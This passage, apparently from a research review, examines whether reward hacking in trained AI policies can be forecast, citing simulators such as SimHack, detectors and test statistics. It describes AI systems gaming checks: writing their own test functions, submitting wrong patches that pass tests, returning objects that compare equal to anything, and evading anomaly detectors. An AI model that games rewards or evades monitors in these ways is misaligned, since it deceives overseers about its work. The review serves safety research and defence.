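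Their explanation starts with a skill that improves smoothly. If a task requires L steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^L. The table shows this for an exploit that needs ten steps.

| Success per step | Average number of successful steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.20 |
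| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

In a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 1.5 successful steps on average, but it raises the chance of completing all ten from 0.11 to 0.60. Steady progress in the number of successful steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to someone who records only full success.

Measuring with too few attempts can make the change look even sharper. At a success rate of 0.50 per step, the exploit works about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with 100 rollouts has a 91 percent chance of recording no successes, which would make the agent appear to lack the ability.

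Schaeffer and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-3 models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined jumps that another researcher had identified by hand in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 percent of these jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

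The calculation holds only if the steps are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that in real answers they are not. If a policy that has learned an exploit gets all ten steps right and any other policy gets them all wrong, the chance of getting all ten right rises no faster than the chance of getting any one right.

The objection applies to some measures of reward hacking more than others. A hack rate usually depends on a cut-off, such as the true reward of 0.1 in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Trip time in the traffic tasks is continuous, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain the drop in true reward there.

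### When a smooth skill causes a sudden loss

Even if an exploit's success rate rises only because the underlying skill improves smoothly, the harm can have a real threshold. A policy that completes nine of the ten steps may gain nothing and do no damage. In that case the designer cares about full success, and counting completed steps would make the rise in danger look more gradual than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they do not claim that sudden abilities are impossible.

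A rank swap can make the threshold even sharper. Suppose honest work always earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The ten-step exploit earns a proxy reward of 2 if it works and 0 if it fails, and its true reward is always 0. At a success rate of 0.92 per step, the exploit earns an average proxy reward of 0.87, so the best policy for the proxy is to do honest work. At 0.94 it earns 1.08, so the best policy is to always try the exploit. The true reward drops from 1 to 0 although the success rate per step has risen by only two percentage points. This drop is real whatever metric is used, because the policy has switched to different behaviour.

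Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still suggests where to look for a warning. As in the ramp example, an experimenter could instruct weaker agents to attempt the exploit, then measure how close their success rate per step is to 0.933, above which the exploit earns more than honest work. The experimenter would need to know the exploit in advance, but a stronger test agent could reveal it.

### Averages that hide two kinds of run

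An average can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose every training run ends with a true reward of 10 if the agent doesn't hack and 2 if it does, and the share of runs with hacking rises in equal steps from 10 to 90 percent over nine network sizes. The average true reward falls steadily from 9.2 to 2.8, passing through 6 at the middle size, though no individual run ends near 6. An experimenter who trains one network per size might see one sudden drop, or rewards that jump back and forth between 10 and 2.

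Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small language models that learned to add. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually.

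No run succeeded until the models reached a minimum number of layers or a minimum width, when a separate group of successful runs abruptly appeared in the distribution. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. If exploits behave the same way, a few runs may find one well before it becomes the usual outcome, and an experimenter with only one or two seeds would probably place the threshold too high.

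Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the split came from all-or-nothing scoring. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and retrained 80 copies on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies never learned to give a valid answer, while others did at least as well as guessing. The two groups still appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time.

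Their experiment on English grammar is closer to reward hacking. The training examples for turning statements into questions fitted both a correct rule based on sentence structure and a wrong one based on word order, so, like a flawed proxy, they did not distinguish the intended behaviour from the unintended one. On new sentences that separate the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. If seven in ten of the six-layer models had scored 100 percent and the rest 0, their average would also have been 70 percent, and a plot of averages would have shown no effect of size.

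None of these experiments involved reward hacking, but they weaken the view that better metrics make every jump disappear. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

Averages over tasks can also hide sudden changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* follows one sorting problem through training. The policy sorted the list at step 20, but at step 40 it returned an object that counts as equal to anything. This happened long before hacking became sustained across all the problems.

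### How to test for a sudden fall

An experimenter should first find roughly where the true reward falls, then train many more sizes in that range. If the fall lies between two networks that differ in size by a factor of three, training ten sizes in between reduces each step to about 10 percent. The steps are larger for very small networks, because the next size above a layer of four units is a layer of five, which has about a quarter more parameters. Testing more sizes can't distinguish a true jump from an extremely steep decline, but it can show that the fall happens within, say, a 10 percent increase in size, which is sudden enough for most decisions.

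Schaeffer and colleagues used a simple score that helps to compare curves. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest results by the typical change between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared change). Ignoring its sign, the score is always 5 for a steady decline over six sizes. It is 16 for true rewards of 10, 10.5, 10, 3, 2.5 and 3, because nearly all the change happens in one step. But a high score from one run per size is weak evidence that a drop is sudden. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, some seeds gave almost straight lines and others gave sharp breaks.

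The experimenter can also fit both a smooth curve and one with a break. The broken curve has more parameters, so it will usually fit better even if there is no real break. A fairer comparison fits both curves with some sizes left out, then checks which one better predicts the results at those sizes. Each kind of curve may be right in some cases. Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that a single smooth power law can produce apparent jumps, accept that some abilities may really follow a law with breaks.

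The experimenter should plot every run, not just the average, and test whether the results form more than one group. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed results are from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. They trained with 80 to 250 random seeds per setting, which is feasible for the small traffic and COVID networks but not for large language models.

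Averages of onset times can also mislead. Deng and colleagues treat onset as a distribution because repeated runs of the same training recipe start to hack at different times. If a run never reaches their threshold, they record its last training step as the onset. Suppose three runs start hacking at step 100 and two never do in 500 steps. The average recorded onset is then step 260, although no run started hacking at that step.

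### How little a clean result proves

If ten independent training runs show no hacking, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of hacking is still about 26 percent per run. When each run has a probability q of hacking, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − q)^10, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.26. For n clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

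| Clean runs | 95 percent upper bound on the chance of hacking per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Only separate training runs count. A thousand rollouts from one trained policy give a lot of evidence about that policy but count as only one run, because a policy trained with another seed might have found the exploit. The bound also applies only to the agent and settings tested, and only to hacking that the experimenter can detect.

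Having only a few training runs also makes it hard to show that a stronger agent hacks more. Suppose none of ten small networks hacks and three of ten large ones do. If size made no difference, all three hacking networks would still be large about one time in ten.

A run may also show no hacking because the agent learned too little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested variants of MONA, a method for preventing reward hacking, and observed no hacking in some pilot runs. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most used a single seed. The paper cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Experimenters should therefore check that the agent has learned to earn a good proxy reward before they count a run as free of hacking.

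## Whether stronger test agents can forecast reward hacking

A test with a stronger agent is a forecast only if the developer uses it to predict how the planned policy will behave before training that policy, and if the training can prove the prediction wrong. The developer may predict whether the policy will hack the reward, which exploit it will use, or when it will start. For example, after seeing a test agent fill the nearest cabinet, the designer of the cleaning robot might predict that the robot to be sold will do the same in half of its attempts by step 20,000. If that robot instead starts pushing things under the sofa at step 5,000, the designer was right that it would hack the reward but wrong about how and when, and a camera inside the cabinets would not have caught it.

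### Forecasting down and forecasting up

A developer can forecast reward hacking in a planned policy by testing a more capable agent or by extrapolating from smaller runs. Smaller runs usually take less compute, but the small agents may lack an ability that an exploit requires, in which case the exploit won't appear in their runs. A more capable agent may find exploits that the planned policy isn't able to use.

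A search found no direct trials of using stronger agents to predict reward hacking in weaker ones. In such a trial, researchers would train stronger agents on many rewards, record a prediction for each reward, then train the planned weaker policies and count how many predictions came true. Several studies have trained policies of different sizes on the same reward, but none seems to have used the larger policies to predict the behavior of the smaller ones in advance.

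Some of their results allow the comparison in retrospect. Ranking Wang's four judges by how early the policy reached the onset threshold of 0.3 gives the same order for the 1.5B policy as for the 0.5B policy, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Using the larger policy's onset step as a forecast for the smaller policy would have given an 8 percent error with the 7B judge, but the forecast would have been 79 percent too late with the Llama judge. A developer could have used the stronger policy to rank these judges, but not to predict reliably when the weaker policy would reach the threshold.

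Other studies come close to testing such forecasts, but without a stronger trained agent. *Reward Under Attack* searches for weaknesses in learned graders of mathematical reasoning, then trains a small policy on two of the graders to see whether ordinary training exploits such weaknesses. Two graders are too few to estimate how often such forecasts would be right. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a policy to find exploits while evading an auditor, but uses it to detect and reduce hacking rather than to predict what another policy will do.

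*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compares the tasks an attacker model could hack with the tasks many other models passed. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 22 percent of 49 bug-fixing tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 found them on 58 percent. Among tasks of similar difficulty, 134 public submissions had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks Sonnet 5.5 flagged as hackable in this way than on the rest. Part of this gap may arise because an attacker can flag only tasks that some patch can pass, while some of the other tasks may be nearly impossible. When the flagged tasks were compared only with other tasks Sonnet 5.5 had passed, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.09), although it was when the paper pooled three runs of the attacker (p = 0.014). The flags therefore gave some information about which tasks other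 models passed, but those models may have passed hackable tasks without hacking them.

### SimHack

The best evidence for forecasting up comes from SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues at Google Research and the University of Illinois published in October 2026. It predicts the onset of reward hacking for a training recipe that nobody has run yet. Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A recipe consists of a starting model, an order of training problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

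The main environment contains 992 programming problems. The instructions say that a function called run_tests will check the program but don't show the function, so a model can write its own version. A program earns full reward if it passes either the real tests or the model's version.

SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each problem it stores three probabilities, which together form its behavioural state: that the model answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does anything else. The starting values come from sampling the untrained planned policy. At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the recipe would use and draws outcomes at random from their probabilities. It then updates the state S according to

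new S ∝ α × S + β,

and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. Here α strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, each weighted by how much its reward differs from the average for the same problem, as in GRPO. Because the outcomes on one problem can change the probabilities on all the others, SimHack can represent a hack that spreads from a few problems to the whole set.

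In the actual program, the update changes the logarithms of the odds. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.10 for a correct answer, 0.02 for a hack and 0.88 for an ordinary failure. If training adds 3 to the log odds of a hack relative to an ordinary failure, it multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20. The three probabilities become 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64. The hack is now common, even though the odds of a correct answer relative to an ordinary failure haven't changed.

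Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe, and predicted the onset for eight recipes with Qwen3-4B. They simulated each of these eight recipes 100 times and had ten real runs of each, which they did not use for fitting. The table gives the error in the median onset, and the last column gives the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe for comparison.

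| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Random order, first version | 13.3 percent | 16.9 percent |
| Random order, second version | 13.8 percent | 27.9 percent |
| Most often hacked problems first | 7.9 percent | 27.4 percent |
| Most often hacked problems last | 18.1 percent | 44.5 percent |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5 percent | 8.8 percent |
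| 32 attempts per problem | 19.3 percent | 40.3 percent |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5 percent | 22.3 percent |
| Average | 11.3 percent | 23.5 percent |

SimHack also ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real median onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. With only eight recipes, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.97.

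The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking did not reach 50 percent before training ended, because the last step counts as the onset in that case. If so, this is the only recipe for which SimHack predicted whether hacking would dominate, not just when. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

An estimate from five real runs is easier to beat than it sounds, because the test exaggerates its error. The researchers split each recipe's ten runs at random and used one half to predict the other, so if the early runs happen to fall into one half, the late ones fall into the other. For averages, the resulting error is exactly twice that of a forecast equal to the ten-run average, and for medians it should be roughly twice. Even somebody who knew the results of all ten runs would therefore have had an error of about 12 percent. SimHack's error of 11.3 percent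 is about as low as this test can measure, which is impressive for a simulator fitted without any 4B training runs.

The researchers also used the forecasts to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand, selected the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on these four and on four ordinary ones. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average in the selected orders than in the ordinary ones, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Part of this improvement came from the hand design, which was meant to delay hacking, rather than from the forecasts. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets of hacking was 0.79.

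The ten small runs took about 133 processor hours, less than three runs of the 4B model at 49 hours each. But SimHack also needs the planned policy's starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 answers to each problem. That came to about a million answers, around 20 times as many as a typical 4B run generates. A developer needs to generate these answers only once and can then compare any number of recipes that start from the same model.

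### What SimHack cannot foresee

SimHack requires the exploit to be known in advance. A detector sorts every answer into one of the three categories, so an exploit it does not recognize counts as "anything else", or as a correct answer if it also passes the real tests. The small model must also be able to use the exploit, because α and β come from its runs. Writing a fake test function takes little skill, but if an exploit first became possible at 4 billion parameters, ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model would contain no examples from which to predict its spread.

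The small and large runs must also use the same problems, since SimHack learns separate values for each problem. A developer who plans to give the larger model harder problems would have no values for them. Both models come from the same family, and the larger is less than seven times the size of the smaller. The researchers included a second loophole that let a program pass by handling only the examples in the problem statement, but they trained each model size on it with only one recipe.

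The forecasts are still just as useful to a developer who has found a loophole, cannot close it and wants to know how long training can safely continue. However, SimHack only predicts when an agent will start using an exploit that the developer has already seen.

### The initial hack rate as a predictor

A much simpler forecast uses only how often the model hacks before training. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. For each rewarded word, she measured how often the model used it before training and how many training steps passed before half the stories contained it.

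| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16 percent | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31 percent | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47 percent | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56 percent | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 percent | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59 percent | 0 |

The order is perfect, though less certain for the rarest words. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times.

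Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, because even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100. This conclusion holds only for hacks that appear during training. With 128 stories per step, a word that appears in 0.16 percent of stories has an 87 percent chance of appearing at least once in the first ten steps. An exploit that the model writes once in a million attempts has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 steps.

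Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take much longer to reach the onset of hacking, and that the same model can reach it at very different times under different training recipes. This is compatible with Li's finding, because Li changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, task and settings the same. When she rewarded the word "silver" and changed how the official part of the task was scored, the onset ranged from step 38 to step 77, even though the prompts and hidden bonus stayed the same. It came earliest when the model had to meet every official requirement to earn any official reward, which it almost never managed, and latest when the model could still improve gradually on the official task.

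A developer can therefore use initial rates to rank exploits within one planned run, but needs more information to compare different models or training recipes. SimHack combines these rates with a model of how training changes them.

### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The initial rate is hard to measure when an exploit is very rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate it for models that reason before they answer. The researchers started the model's reasoning with words that tend to lead to an exploit, measured how often the model then cheated, and multiplied that rate by the probability that the model would start with those words on its own. If a model starts that way once in a million answers and then cheats half the time, exploits that begin this way occur once in two million answers.

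The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most of the early exploits seemed accidental and followed ordinary reasoning, so the supplied openings missed them. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it separated all six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded 10 percent from all ten in which it did not.

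That perfect score came from an easy test. The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat by fine-tuning it on examples of cheating rather than by reinforcement learning, and most of the ten negative cases came from models that had seen no such examples. EleutherAI calls the results promising but inconclusive. Like the precursor score in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which gave about 40 steps' warning, the method works within a single run, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop a run but not whether to start one.

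### False alarms and misses

A stronger test agent raises a false alarm when it finds an exploit that the planned policy never uses, either because the policy lacks the skill or because its training ends too soon. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an adversarial benchmark of grading rubrics written by language models, gives an example of how much the search for exploits matters. In one experiment, the researchers removed the adversary, had an ordinary model write five answers to each of 18 tasks, and selected the answer that the rubric scored highest. The selected answer was dishonest in 28 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent for an answer chosen at random. In those 28 percent, none of the five answers was honest, so an honest answer scored highest whenever there was one. A longer search or a full training run might still have found the rubrics' flaws.

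The opposite error is a miss, in which the stronger agent behaves well but the planned policy hacks. This can happen when the stronger agent is able to do the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Sonnet 5.5 was told to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. When it could not see the real fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were real fixes anyway, because solving the problem was the shortest way to pass. A weaker model that couldn't find the fix might have cheated. An experimenter who counted all 91 patches as exploits would instead have raised false alarms.

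A stronger test agent can also fail to reveal reward hacking because it learns the exploit slowly or not at all. When EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models on exploitable programming problems, the gap between the flawed and the secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward, even though every problem contained a hint about its exploit. In a small but direct example from Prime Intellect, Li told models of 1 and 3 billion parameters that they could optimize for any scoring patterns, and secretly rewarded "silver". The 1B model's hacking began to rise rapidly at step 51, while the 3B model did not hack within 100 steps. A developer using the 3B model as the test agent for the 1B model would have expected no hacking during that time.

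Screening often misses flaws in the environments of large training projects, although the screening agents differ from a stronger agent trained on the reward. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), its developers audited their training environments before launch, then merged 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code during the run. Some fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits, but several environments had leaked the answers. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run a simulated shop, distinguishes environments that no current model exploits from environments that no optimizer could benefit from exploiting. Its developers turn every exploit they find into a permanent test and rerun all the tests after each change, which guards against known flaws but not new ones.

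### How much an alarm should change a developer's mind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planned policy would hack 30 percent of a developer's rewards. The stronger test agent finds a hack for 80 percent of those rewards, and for 25 percent of the rewards that the planned policy would not hack. Among 1,000 rewards, the results would be:

| | Planned policy hacks | Planned policy does not hack | Share hacked |
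|---|---|---|---|
| Test agent hacks | 240 | 175 | 58 percent |
| Test agent does not hack | 60 | 525 | 10 percent |

An alarm from the test agent raises the estimated risk of reward hacking from 30 to 58 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to a third of its initial value, but neither is conclusive. These figures also depend on how common flawed rewards are. If the planned policy would hack only 5 percent of the rewards, an alarm from the same test agent would mean a risk of 14 percent, and most repairs would be to rewards the policy would not have hacked.

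Whether the test is worth running depends on how much a hacked run costs relative to a repair. If repairs always work, the test changes the developer's decision only when a hacked run costs between 1.7 and ten times as much as a repair. Above that range, the developer should repair every reward, because even a 10 percent risk is too high. Below it, repairing isn't worthwhile even after an alarm. Outside the range, the test could still reveal what needs repairing, which is probably its more important use for a developer who has already decided to make repairs.

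Nobody seems to have measured the detection rate or the false-alarm rate of a stronger test agent, so a developer who sees an alarm today cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

### Trends and trusted policies

Pan and colleagues argue that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch all reward hacking. A curve fitted to the smaller networks' results would not have predicted any of the phase transitions. SimHack does not refute this, because its small models already used the same exploit as the larger ones.

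Training a stronger agent goes past the transition to reward hacking but may not show at what size it occurs. If a pilot agent a quarter of the planned size behaves well and a test agent 16 times the planned size hacks, the transition lies between those sizes, and the planned policy could be on either side of it. Only agents close to the planned size can narrow the range.

As a fallback, Pan and colleagues propose detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized one that people have found acceptable. The new policy has to exist first, so this isn't a forecast, but it could catch a bad policy before anyone uses it and doesn't require measuring the true reward. At regular intervals, the detectors measure the difference between the two policies' action probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which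 are 0 when the probabilities are identical. The anomaly score is either the average difference over the rollout or the largest difference minus the smallest.

The researchers report each detector's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) on Polynomaly, their collection of labelled policies. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent.

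| Task | Problematic and acceptable policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, misweighted | 7 and 3 | 81.0 percent | 81.0 percent | 76.2 percent |
| On-ramp, wrong scope | 9 and 7 | 74.6 percent | 74.6 percent | 57.1 percent |
| On-ramp, mean velocity | 7 and 16 | 52.7 percent | 55.4 percent | 71.4 percent |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 and 3 | 88.9 percent | 88.9 percent | 74.1 percent |
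| COVID, no political cost | 6 and 7 | 45.2 percent | 59.5 percent | 88.1 percent |

The scores range from 45 to 89 percent, and every detector scores below 60 percent on at least one task. Small differences mean little because there are so few policies. The first row has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so 81.0 and 76.2 percent differ by a single pair.

A plausible explanation for the COVID result is that the larger networks, which tightened restrictions earlier, may have disagreed with the trusted policy only briefly. An average can make a short but important disagreement look small. For example, if two policies agree on 190 of 200 days and differ by 0.33 on the other ten, the average difference is 0.017 but the range is 0.33.

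A large difference also doesn't prove that a policy is bad, because a policy that does the job much better than the trusted one will behave differently too. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers use a detector's score in training, the policy may learn to evade the detector.

### A trial that would measure forecasting skill

A trial could start with about 100 rewards for tasks in which the experimenters can compute the true reward. Some should contain known flaws, and others should be repaired versions of the same rewards, so that the sound ones resemble the flawed ones. Otherwise the trial would be too easy, like EleutherAI's test of its indicators. Even 100 rewards would give an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If the planned policy hacks 30 of them and the test agent warned about 24 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 61 to 92 percent.

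One team would train stronger agents at, say, two, four and eight times the planned size. For each reward, it would record the probability that the planned policy will hack, the exploits it expects and the range of training steps in which it expects hacking to begin. A second team, without access to these predictions, would train the planned policies with at least ten seeds per reward and inspect their rollouts. Even ten runs without hacking would be consistent with a hacking chance of up to 26 percent per run. Both teams would have to agree beforehand on what counts as hacking and what share of attempts must involve it to mark the onset.

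Testing the forecasts requires leaving the rewards unchanged between the two stages. In ordinary development, developers repair the rewards, so they never test the forecasts. For example, when Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6, the developers repaired what their searching agent found and, as *MiMo-V2.6* explains, set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero during training. The low hack rate that followed is little evidence of what the policy would have done with the original rewards.

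Predictions of whether the policy hacks would be measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for hacking and 0 for no hacking. Lower scores are better. In the invented example above, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 30 percent scores 0.21. One who gives 58 percent after an alarm and 10 percent after no alarm scores 0.155, which is 26 percent lower. To score predictions of which exploits appear, the teams could count how many of the planned policy's exploits were on the list and how many listed exploits never appeared. To score predictions of when hacking starts, they could use the median error and rank correlation that Deng and colleagues used.

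The stronger agents should also forecast reward hacking better than simpler methods do: the share of all rewards that the planned policy hacks, its initial hack rate, and small runs that use the same amount of computing. Comparing the three sizes of test agent would show whether forecasts get worse as the test agent differs more from the planned policy. If they do, a developer should choose an agent only slightly stronger than the planned policy, even though it will reveal fewer flaws.

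For language models, the trial would take about 38,000 processor hours at the rates in Deng and colleagues' experiments, four times what they used. This assumes the 0.6B model is the planned policy, the 4B model is the only test agent, and each reward gets five test runs. The traffic and COVID networks would need far less compute. Using SimHack in reverse would need even less, by fitting it to the 4B runs and predicting the onsets of the 0.6B model. The data for this already exist, and Deng and colleagues plan to release them. However, this first step would test only whether the timing of a known exploit can be predicted.

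The largest models may have no stronger test agent, so even a successful trial would not help with them. Their developers can instead search harder with the planned policy itself or rely on weaker models. Gao and colleagues took the first approach when they used data on drawing 1,000 answers to predict the effect of drawing 60,000. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a test of the second, in which a small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked and repaired 102 command-line tasks with full access to the checking code. After the repairs, the success rate of attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 5 fell from 70 to 12 percent, but it was still 63 percent when Opus 5 could also read the checking code.
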